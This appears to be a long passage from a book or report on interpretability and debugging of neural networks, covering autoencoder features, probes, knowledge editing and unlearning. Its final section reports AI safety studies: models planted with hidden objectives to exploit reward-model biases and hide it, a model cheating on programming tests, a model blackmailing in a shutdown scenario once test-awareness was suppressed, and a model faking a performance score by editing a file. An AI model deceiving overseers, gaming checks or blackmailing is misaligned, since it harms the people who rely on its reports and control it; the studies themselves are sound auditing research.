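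Experiments with artificial data confirmed the cause. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Many real features are related this way. For example, every lorry is a vehicle, and every German sentence is text. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity reduced absorption in some cases but did not eliminate it.

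An engineer who relied on the S entry would see a zero on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model had misread the word. The usual way of labelling an entry, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, would not reveal this gap, because those texts would all contain words that start with S. To find it, she would have to collect words that start with S and check for ones where the entry is zero.

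A label can also fail when an entry is only weakly active. Suppose an entry is active on 1,000 passages, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about yachts. The label "yachts" is right for those 20 even if the other 980 are about any kind of travel. The label may also be right above some threshold and wrong below it, in which case the entry's meaning depends on the size of its coefficient.

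### New kinds of text

Probes can fail on unfamiliar text too. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read numbers from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained some on artificial arithmetic and others on ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Both kinds worked on new examples of the type of text they were trained on. The probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic, but those trained on arithmetic did not generalize to ordinary sentences.

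A single probe could read the numbers in both settings, so the problem was in the arithmetic probes and not in the model's code for numbers. They had probably learned to rely on something that holds only in formulaic text. The failures that Yuchi and colleagues found between decimals and scientific notation are harder to interpret, since the model may use different directions for the two formats. When a probe fails on new text, an engineer therefore has to train another one on a mixture of old and new text before she can tell whether the feature has moved.

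Probes for numbers transferred well between layers, except the first and last. The researchers also trained probes on all but one of a model's layers. In six models, these probes read numbers from the left-out layer with nearly perfect accuracy if it was a middle layer. So this feature keeps its meaning through most of the network's depth.

Findings about a model's internals may also fail to hold under intervention or on new inputs. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. It also cites a circuit (a set of components identified as responsible for a behaviour) that explained the model's behaviour on the test prompts but was unreliable on other inputs.

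### Networks with random weights

A sensible control is to apply the same methods to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, the reconstructions and the descriptions of the entries scored about as well as they did for trained models.

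An entry in a random network can have an accurate description because the input already has structure. The network receives each word as a different vector, and random weights don't erase all the differences. An entry that responds only to the word "lorry" can therefore have a perfect label even though the network has learned nothing about lorries. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

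When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of entries that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, although descriptions could still score highly. Reappearance is therefore a useful extra check, but it can't establish what an entry means, because an entry may reappear in every run and have the wrong label each time.

### Agreement between models

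Researchers asked whether the same design learns the same features twice before they asked whether different models share features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier, each starting from different random weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. The researchers compared neurons by the correlation of their activations over thousands of photographs, a measure that does not depend on each neuron's arbitrary scale.

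Li and colleagues found that some neurons in one network had nearly perfect counterparts in another, while for others in the first layer the best correlation was about 0.3. Groups of neurons often covered similar subspaces even when the individual neurons differed. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent variation among human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth without a counterpart. Gerasimov's group found much the same pattern in autoencoder dictionaries eleven years later.

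Language models' representations match much more closely for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues compared the input vectors of number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They calculated how similar each number's vector was to every other number's within a model, then checked whether these similarities matched across models. This comparison ignores rotations, so it doesn't require coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in two models. Every pair of models matched more closely on numbers than on a random sample of other tokens, though some Phi models fitted less well. When the researchers broke the vectors into waves of different periods, the 63 strongest waves were the same in every model.

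The match between waves is weak evidence on its own, because the same peaks appear even when the training text contains almost no information about what numbers mean. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number was overall. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks as before, but a linear probe could no longer predict a number's remainder better than chance.

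The useful form of the code requires more from the data. Fu and colleagues scored their probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. On the original text, a transformer scored 96 for telling odd numbers from even and 85 for the last digit. Scores fell when the researchers swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the words around them. Scores also fell when each training sequence contained only one or two numbers, or when the model could use only a few tokens of context.

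Architecture also mattered. The LSTM trained on the same text rose above chance only with residual connections. Different optimisers produced the same peaks but different probe scores.

When the researchers trained models only on addition, tokenisation affected whether the models learned circular codes for numbers. If the tokeniser cuts numbers into groups of three digits, a model that adds 1,567 and 2,800 must work out that 567 + 800 leaves 367 in the last group and carries 1. This is arithmetic on a circle with period 1,000, and the models learned circular codes to do it. If each number is a single token, a model can solve the task in several ways, and whether it learned a circular code varied with the optimiser.

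Ordinary pretrained models nevertheless represent numbers in broadly similar ways. Fu and colleagues found that probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. An engineer can reasonably expect a new language model to represent last digits in a form that a linear probe can read, but she still has to find the directions again. Numbers are also unusually regular, so other features may be less consistent across models.

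### Several explanations of one network

Even if a network's features were completely stable, researchers could disagree about how it uses them. For example, a network that adds three digits, i, j and k, might hold them in three neurons in its middle layer and output their sum. One researcher could say that it first computes i + j and then adds k, while another could say that it first computes j + k and then adds i.

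The swapping test that Geiger and colleagues use supports both explanations. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the middle layer is (1, 2, 3). Suppose a second run has the digits 5, 6 and 5. To insert the second run's i + j, which is 11, a researcher moves the first run's activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) until its first two coordinates add up to 11. This gives (5, 6, 3), and the output is 14, the expected 11 + 3. To insert the second run's j + k, also 11, she moves the original activation along (0, 1, 1) instead and gets (1, 5, 6). The output is 12, the expected 1 + 11. Both explanations pass the test for all digits, but the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

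*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports this kind of ambiguity at every stage. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms passed every swapping test on the same network, and one algorithm perfectly fitted more than one subspace. More test inputs of the same kind would not have distinguished between these explanations, which already had perfect scores.

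Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore state what their evidence can identify. A claim is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one answer, apart from differences that don't matter for the claim. In the adding network, raising i by 1 raises the output by 1 under both explanations, so a researcher can safely report that effect. The swaps don't identify the order of the additions.

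They also want each claim to match the kind of evidence behind it. If a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, the researcher has shown that refusal is decodable. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she has shown a causal effect on the prompts she tested. Neither result shows that she has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will occur with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. To study one prompt, she can run the model again with a chosen activation changed. But the result applies to that prompt and that change, and extending it to others requires assumptions about the mechanism.

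The data can also make a feature impossible to identify. If every favourable review in a collection is about a comedy and every unfavourable one is about a horror film, no method can separate favourable language from comedy without further information. Joshi and colleagues prefer methods that use pairs of texts in which some properties change and others stay the same. These methods can provably recover the changing properties, though not their order or scale, as long as those properties don't always change together.

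Some researchers consider these requirements unnecessary and prefer to judge a method by whether it improves a measurable result. If a steering vector stops a model from giving dangerous advice in thousands of varied tests, its developers may not care whether it has a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues accept that such results are useful, but reply that the tests alone aren't enough to predict when the method will stop working.

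An explanation may also hold at one level and fail at another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. They recommend treating the choice of level (neuron, feature, subspace or circuit) as a hypothesis to test. In the adding network, for example, reordering the neurons can make "the second neuron holds j" false while "the output is the sum of three digits" remains true.

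### The strong feature hypothesis

According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers have hoped that autoencoders would eventually list every feature in a model. Someone could then search the list to check, for instance, that the model never lies. This plan depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's entire computation consists of features, each with its own direction, that people can understand one at a time. A weaker claim, that networks represent many properties along directions, has much better support and is enough to make autoencoders useful.

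The results on dictionary size count against the strong version, because they suggest there is no natural point at which to stop dividing features. "Vehicle" could be one feature or a combination of cars, lorries and bicycles, each of which could be divided further. With enough entries, an autoencoder could produce perfect reconstructions by giving every training example its own entry, but the resulting list would explain nothing.

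Some variables may also have a clear role in a computation without describing anything in the input. Suppose a program finds a car's stopping distance by simulating its motion in steps of a hundredth of a second, and a variable counts the steps. Someone who looked only at the inputs with the highest counts might label the variable "fast cars". The label would be roughly right, but it would miss what the variable does. To learn that, they would have to read the loop that uses it.

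A network could even follow a rule that none of its variables represents. The stopping-distance program returns four times the distance whenever the speed doubles, but it doesn't store that rule anywhere. Its only variables are v, a and d, so a reader would have to work out the rule from the formula. Similarly, a list of a network's features would not include every rule that follows from how the network combines them. Current dictionaries also leave part of the computation unexplained.

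None of these objections rules out basic units that are smaller than human concepts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, make the case for such units, which they call atoms. They require that a few atoms at a time can rebuild each activation and that different combinations remain distinguishable. If at most K atoms are active at once, a sufficient condition is

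μ < 1/(2K − 1),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms. Three directions 120 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.5. This is below the limit of 1 for a single active atom but above the limit of 1/3 for two. With two active, the combination can indeed be ambiguous, since the first two directions at strength 1 add up to the third at strength −1.

They measured overlap with a formula that gives the same result after any invertible linear change to the activations and the dictionary, so that it wouldn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. They tested a new autoencoder whose dictionary entries can have positive or negative coefficients. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed 97 per cent of the variance in activations for Wikipedia text and scored 99.8 per cent on a measure of how nearly the entries meet the condition. A TopK autoencoder reconstructed 89 per cent of the variance and scored 39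 per cent on the measure. Across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, dictionaries that scored higher on this measure tended to have entries with more consistent meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

They call the measure "stability", but it does not test whether an atom reappears when the autoencoder is retrained. The condition guarantees that a given dictionary offers only one way to build an activation from a few atoms, but more than one dictionary can meet it. The two sets of three perpendicular atoms described earlier both meet it perfectly, because the overlaps within each set are zero, yet no atom in one set matches an atom in the other.

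The atoms also rarely correspond to human concepts. The researchers compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken word meanings into basic components. Only about 1 per cent of these components could be recovered from a single atom. Most required more than six atoms, often from different layers. So even if the atoms are the right units for describing a network, an engineer checking one human concept will usually have to read several of them together.

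## Why a learned function is hard to debug

Debugging usually takes five steps. An engineer states what the correct result should be, reproduces the fault, locates it, changes the cause and checks that nothing else broke. In the hand-written stopping-distance program, where somebody had entered 72 as a speed in metres per second, the engineer could do all five in a few minutes. Each step is harder when a network has learned the function from examples, and unreadable values are only one reason.

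### A network trained on mixed units

Suppose a company trains a small network on records of braking tests to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed and braking rate. The speeds should be in metres per second, but one recording device stored them in kilometres per hour and nobody noticed. Suppose also that every car brakes at 5 m/s², so the correct stopping distance from a speed of v metres per second is v²/10 metres.

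A recorded speed of 36 is now ambiguous. Most of these records come from cars travelling at 36 m/s, which need 129.6 metres to stop. The rest come from the faulty device, which stored 36 for cars travelling at 10 m/s, which stop in 10 metres. If one in five of the records comes from the faulty device, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.8 × 129.6 + 0.2 × 10, or about 106 metres. This is about 24 metres too short for a car that is really travelling at 36 m/s.

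No car in the tests reached 72 m/s, so every record with a speed of 72 comes from the faulty device. The network therefore learns to return about 40 metres for an input of 72. This is right for a driver who enters kilometres per hour, but 478 metres too short for one who enters metres per second as instructed.

### Stating what is correct

During training, the loss function serves as the specification, and by that standard the network has no fault. At a speed of 36, its mean squared error is about 2,290. The correct formula has a higher error, about 2,860, because it misses a fifth of the recorded distances by 119.6 metres. Testing the network on records held back from training doesn't help, since the faulty device produced some of those too. The engineer needs a standard from outside the records, such as the laws of motion or a new test with a speedometer she trusts.

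Physics provides a formula here, but people mostly train networks for tasks that have none. Nobody can write down the function that turns a photograph into the word "dog" or a report into a good summary. The training examples are then the most detailed description of the task that exists, and any mistakes in them become part of the task.

Even correct training examples leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper reports that such models can behave very differently in use, with examples from fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

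Suppose the company corrects its records, but all of them come from dry roads. It trains two copies of the network from different random weights, and both have the same test error. On ice, a car at 20 m/s might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 200 metres to stop. One copy could return 180 metres and the other 90, and the engineer couldn't use the test score to choose between them.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as a ratio of two volumes. The first is the volume of the largest set of models that all fit the training and validation data but give different predictions on other data. The second is the volume of all the models that the design allows. The larger the ratio, the more the outcome depends on chance, such as the random starting weights.

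### Reproducing the fault

If a driver complains about the prediction at 36 m/s, the engineer can enter 36 and get 106 metres again, because the weights no longer change.

Finding out which other inputs have the same fault takes more work. One complaint doesn't show whether the network is wrong only near 36 or for all fast cars. She might try other speeds and find that the prediction is 2 metres short at 20 m/s and 35 metres short at 40 m/s, then falls sharply at higher speeds. Because this network has only one input, she can see all this on one graph. A language model's prompts don't lie along an axis, so she would have to guess which changes in wording matter.

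She may also be unable to reproduce the process that caused the fault. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) studied knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to a Mistral model in three different orders. All three runs damaged the model's judgement of which documents to trust, but the worst did more than three times as much damage as the mildest.

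### Locating the fault

If a programmer forgets to convert kilometres per hour, the error is in the line that should have done the conversion. In their paper on *iNNspector*, a system for inspecting networks, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) note that in deep learning there is often no definite connection between an error and its source.

To see why, suppose four neurons handle speeds up to 40. They compute ReLU(v), ReLU(v − 10), ReLU(v − 20) and ReLU(v − 30), and the network multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Weights of 1, 2, 2 and 2 would give exactly the right distance at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m/s. Training on the mixed records gives 1, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 instead. (Further neurons, which are zero up to 40, bring the prediction down to 40 metres at a speed of 72.) For a speed of 36 the four neurons hold 36, 26, 16 and 6, so the output is

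36 + 46.8 + 19.2 + 4.2 = 106.2.

None of the weights looks wrong on its own, and the conversion factor of 3.6 appears nowhere. Training adjusted each weight to fit all the records on which its neuron was active, so the correct and incorrect records influenced the same weights.

The engineer could add the missing 24 metres by raising any one of the four weights. The table shows what each edit would do at other speeds.

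| | 20 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance, if the speed is in m/s | 40 | 90 | 130 | 160 | 518 |
| Network before editing | 38 | 78 | 106 | 125 | 40 |
| First weight raised by 0.67 | 51 | 98 | 130 | 152 | 88 |
| Second weight raised by 0.92 | 47 | 96 | 130 | 153 | 97 |
| Third weight raised by 1.5 | 38 | 93 | 130 | 155 | 118 |
| Fourth weight raised by 4 | 38 | 78 | 130 | 165 | 208 |

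All four edits correct the prediction at 36, so correcting it by changing a weight doesn't show that the fault was in that weight. The size of a neuron's contribution is also a poor guide to where the fault is. The second neuron contributes the most at 36, almost 47 metres, but raising the third weight gives better predictions between 20 and 40.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, which tries to find the layers that hold a fact. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then rerun the noisy version with the original activations restored in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers appear to hold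 information about the fact.

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. If an edit raised the probability of the new answer from p to p′, its score was

(p′ − p)/(1 − p),

so a change from 0.2 to 0.6 would score 0.5. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with stronger tracing results had slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8.

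These figures may exaggerate the mismatch. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. If edits work almost anywhere, an engineer can change a fact without knowing where it is stored, and she can't infer its location from a successful edit.

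In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this second point. Earlier researchers had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness in a language model. Adding a steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads was much less effective. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit at each set of heads. The random heads now worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

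In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested location methods on facts they had planted in known weights. They trained models on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's details could change only their own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. The researchers then applied unlearning methods, which aim to delete chosen information, to three of the groups. They measured precision as the probability that a weight holding the information shows more sign of deletion than one that doesn't hold it, so 0.5 is chance.

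For email addresses in a model with a billion parameters, the most precise existing method scored 0.515. Another method was given the right weights and could change only those, so its score of 0.915 was expected. The existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well, but the other method preserved other knowledge better, and fewer of the addresses it deleted returned after further training. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally good at keeping deleted details from returning.

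So the true location of a fact is useful if an engineer can find it, but ordinary knowledge may not have as definite a location as the planted facts did. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact, because if the fact remains in the residual stream, other parts of the network might still extract it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing particular attention heads can remove a targeted capability. However, most editing research concerns single facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether its findings about location apply to other kinds of learning.

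### Faults outside the dictionary

The engineer could look for the fault among the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of examining weights. The autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activations exactly, so she also needs to know how much of the model's behaviour depends on the part it leaves out.

Researchers measure this by replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, using reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, performance fell by 10 per cent when researchers trained the dictionary on data for the task, and by 40 per cent when they trained it on general text.

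Other ways of reporting the same drop in performance can make it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 12 if researchers delete a layer's activations and to 3 if they replace them with the reconstruction. The dictionary then recovers 90 per cent of the difference, although a language model is seriously worse at a loss of 3 than at 2.

A small error in the activations can also have a large effect on the output. At a speed of 36, the four neurons in the braking network hold (36, 26, 16, 6). A reconstruction of (36, 26, 16, 0) captures 98.4 per cent of the squared length. But if the engineer had raised the fourth weight to 4.7, the missing 6 would account for 28 of the predicted 130 metres.

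Some researchers add the missing part back as a separate term, called an error node, to make the total exact again. If an engineer traces a fault to an error node, she learns only that the dictionary doesn't describe it. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of this error can be predicted from the activation, so it isn't just noise. They also report that dictionaries trained on general text usually lack good entries for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have them. An engineer may therefore need to guess the kind of fault before she trains the dictionary.

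Newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately than the ones measured on GPT-2 and GPT-4, but even a small remaining error can matter on the rare inputs where the model fails.

### Changing the cause

The best way to repair the braking network is to correct the records and train it again. With the formula, the engineer can easily identify the bad records. A car that stops in 40 metres while decelerating at 5 m/s² must have been travelling at 20 m/s, so a recorded speed of 72 is 3.6 times too high. But if she has the formula, she doesn't need the network. Without the formula, she might notice the problem only if the records also include which device produced them.

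Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most repairs, so developers edit its weights or train it further on corrections. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of updating five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The updates were findings from clinical trials, such as that one colon cancer treatment is inferior to another. They added 283 of these facts in weekly batches, then asked the models about each fact in its original wording, in a new wording, with the treatments in reverse order, and through open questions such as requests for a recommendation.

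On average, further training raised accuracy by 49 percentage points on the original questions, 36 on the reworded ones and 19 on the reversed ones, but by almost nothing on open questions. GRACE, an editing method that stores corrections separately and looks them up, gained 46 points on the original wording and 0.5 when the wording changed. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, the models improved by about 20 to 50 points on every type of question, so the questions were not simply too hard.

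Correcting a unit conversion in a written program corrects every speed, because the same line of code converts them all. But the models in this experiment often learned the new answer to one question without changing the answers that should follow from it. An engineer who tests a repair only on the original complaint could easily miss that the related answers are still wrong.

### Checking that nothing else broke

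The same updates damaged other knowledge. Thede and colleagues found that when they used further training to make the updates, accuracy on earlier updates fell by 20 to 30 percentage points as new ones arrived. General behaviour, such as following instructions about format, worsened by 3.5 to 5.6 per cent. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which rewrite selected weights, did more harm, lowering scores on open comparison questions by as much as 59 points. Retrieving documents when the model answers had almost no side effects because it does not change the weights, but the gain on the original questions was also small, at 11 points for one such method.

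These rates depend heavily on the facts and methods used. In a second experiment, on facts from Wikidata, four editing and training methods lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by at most 2.2 points.

Editing a model can also cause side effects that a general benchmark doesn't detect. Anand tested whether editing changes how a model chooses between its memory and a document that contradicts it. In his most careful setup, he made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B by training a small set of additional weights. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was 62.75 per cent before and after. But on facts he had not edited, its confidence became a much worse guide to whether it had relied on the right source. Its accuracy when given retrieved documents, some of them misleading, fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent.

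Anand found that random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on the model's judgement. The edit also did other damage, roughly tripling the model's perplexity on ordinary text. His paper is a single-author preprint. Every question in the document test came with misleading material, so normal use should cause fewer errors. Three of his five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU but still scored perfectly on the usual test of whether the edits had worked.

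Anand also tried to locate the damage from MEMIT, which changes five layers. Applying the changes to any one layer alone had almost no effect on the model's judgement, and undoing them in any one layer removed only about half the damage. Examining the layers one at a time would therefore have missed the cause, even though he knew exactly which weights had changed.

Other methods look safer. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses a model with a separate memory of vectors for short word sequences, and changes only the vectors for particular sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, although its score on one task fell further. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss on six standard benchmarks after editing models that fill in masked words. However, standard benchmarks would also have missed most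 of the harm in Anand's most careful setup.

No one could safely repair a network if every change affected everything it does. How far a change spreads depends partly on how much the network uses the same structure for different subjects, which researchers call entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by training six small language models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights, and they varied how long this restriction lasted. The longer it lasted, the more the model separated biology from other subjects.

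Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make each model forget biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. The error bars overlap for the third method, and the researchers acknowledge that the new training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. But the data and forgetting methods were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Developers can therefore make later repairs safer by changing how they train a network.

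### Tests, logs and rollback

Large conventional systems are opaque too. No one person understands every line of a bank's payment software, but engineers keep it running with tests, logs and the ability to return to an earlier version. They rarely need to know what every variable means, so it may seem unreasonable to require that level of understanding for a neural network.

As with ordinary programs, developers can run thousands of tests on a network, record every input and output, and undo a bad edit completely by restoring an old file of weights.

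However, rollback requires a version without the fault, and the braking network never had one. Tests require someone to know the right answers. Logs help in a payment system because they record quantities that a programmer chose and named, such as an account balance, so an engineer can trace a wrong payment back to the first wrong entry. A log of a network's activations would contain every intermediate value, but it would not show which ones should have been different.

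An engineer can also debug part of a conventional system without understanding the whole. In a payment system, for example, she can read the function that calculates interest, and its documentation should describe its inputs and outputs. Once she has traced a fault to that function, she can ignore most of the rest of the system. Old systems with poor documentation and many hidden dependencies lack these advantages and can be nearly as hard to repair as a neural network.

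### What readable values would change

The four neurons in the braking network are easy to read. Each holds the amount by which the entered speed exceeds 0, 10, 20 or 30. The network is also tiny, so neither unreadable hidden values nor size can explain why its fault is hard to find. The immediate problem is that 106 metres gives the lowest loss. Labelling more values inside the network would not show the engineer that this answer is wrong. She needs a specification for that, as she does for the two networks that differ on ice.

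The input in the example lacks a stable meaning, because a speed of 36 is in metres per second in some records and kilometres per hour in others. If the company had stored a unit with each speed, an ordinary check could have found the fault before training.

Scale also makes debugging harder. A language model accepts too many inputs for anyone to test them all, and a model with billions of weights has too many possible side effects to check after each edit. Readable values would help an engineer choose what to test by showing which other tasks use the part she wants to change. Her edit could still affect those tasks, because they would all use the same weights.

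Unreadable values matter most when the engineer is trying to find out why an answer is wrong. Suppose a larger braking network internally computes the probability that the entered speed is in kilometres per hour, and uses it to average the two possible distances. If she could identify that value and saw 0.2 for a speed of 36, she would know to check the units in the records. Otherwise, she knows only that the prediction is 24 metres too short, and she could change many different weights to correct it.

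## Faults found and repaired through a model's internals

An early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that a tool for reading activations helped its researchers find training data that caused this. The braking network's fault also lay in its training data, but here the model's internal values helped researchers find the cause. Few published cases trace a fault from an internal value to its cause in the training data. More often, researchers use a model's internals to notice a fault or to show which directions control it, then repair the model by training it further.

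The tool was a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) includes a transcript with the same kind of fault. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

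The paper warns that such descriptions may include details that the activation doesn't contain. The second copy can ignore a false detail and still rebuild the activation, so an engineer can use the descriptions as clues but still has to check the data.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They taught a language model that reward models, the networks that score its answers during training, have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. For the fault, they trained the model to exploit these biases without admitting it.

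Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, so the result doesn't show how much reading the activations contributed.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with a language model acting as an investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses. The table shows how often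 one of them was right.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
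| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that use activations helped on only one of the four kinds of model, those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the milder training against confession. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. After the harsher training, which also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

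Autoencoders did help in one case, where a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because its entries about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the methods that only use prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

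An investigator can also miss a fault when a tool supplies the right clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder's entries mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, think better agents might get more out of such tools. But their planted behaviours may have left clearer traces in the activations than faults that arise during ordinary training.

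### Reading words from an activation

The July 2026 paper tests another tool, the Jacobian lens, on the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream h would change the stream at the final layer, and average this over a thousand prompts and over later positions in each text:

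J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying the activation h by J estimates its effect on the final layer. The lens then applies the model's usual normalisation and output weights to get a score for every token.

An older tool, the logit lens, skips J and applies the output weights directly to h. Suppose h is (2, 1), the output weights for "ant" are (1, 0) and those for "spider" are (0, 1). The logit lens scores "ant" at 2 and "spider" at 1. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, J turns h into (1, 2), and "spider" correctly scores higher. The word list also meets the test of meaningfulness, because if someone rotates the stream and adjusts the weights to match, J changes too and every token keeps its score.

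At the start of the model's answers, the words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the 25 highest-ranked tokens, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the model that had the objective. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would see them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would still have to discover which biases the model exploits.

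The lens also helped researchers discover that a safety test had made a model look safer than it was. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, it did so in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

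Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the company's checks of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that stored the score. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". This helps an engineer distinguish deliberate faking from a mistake, though a log of the model's actions would have been enough to find the edit itself.

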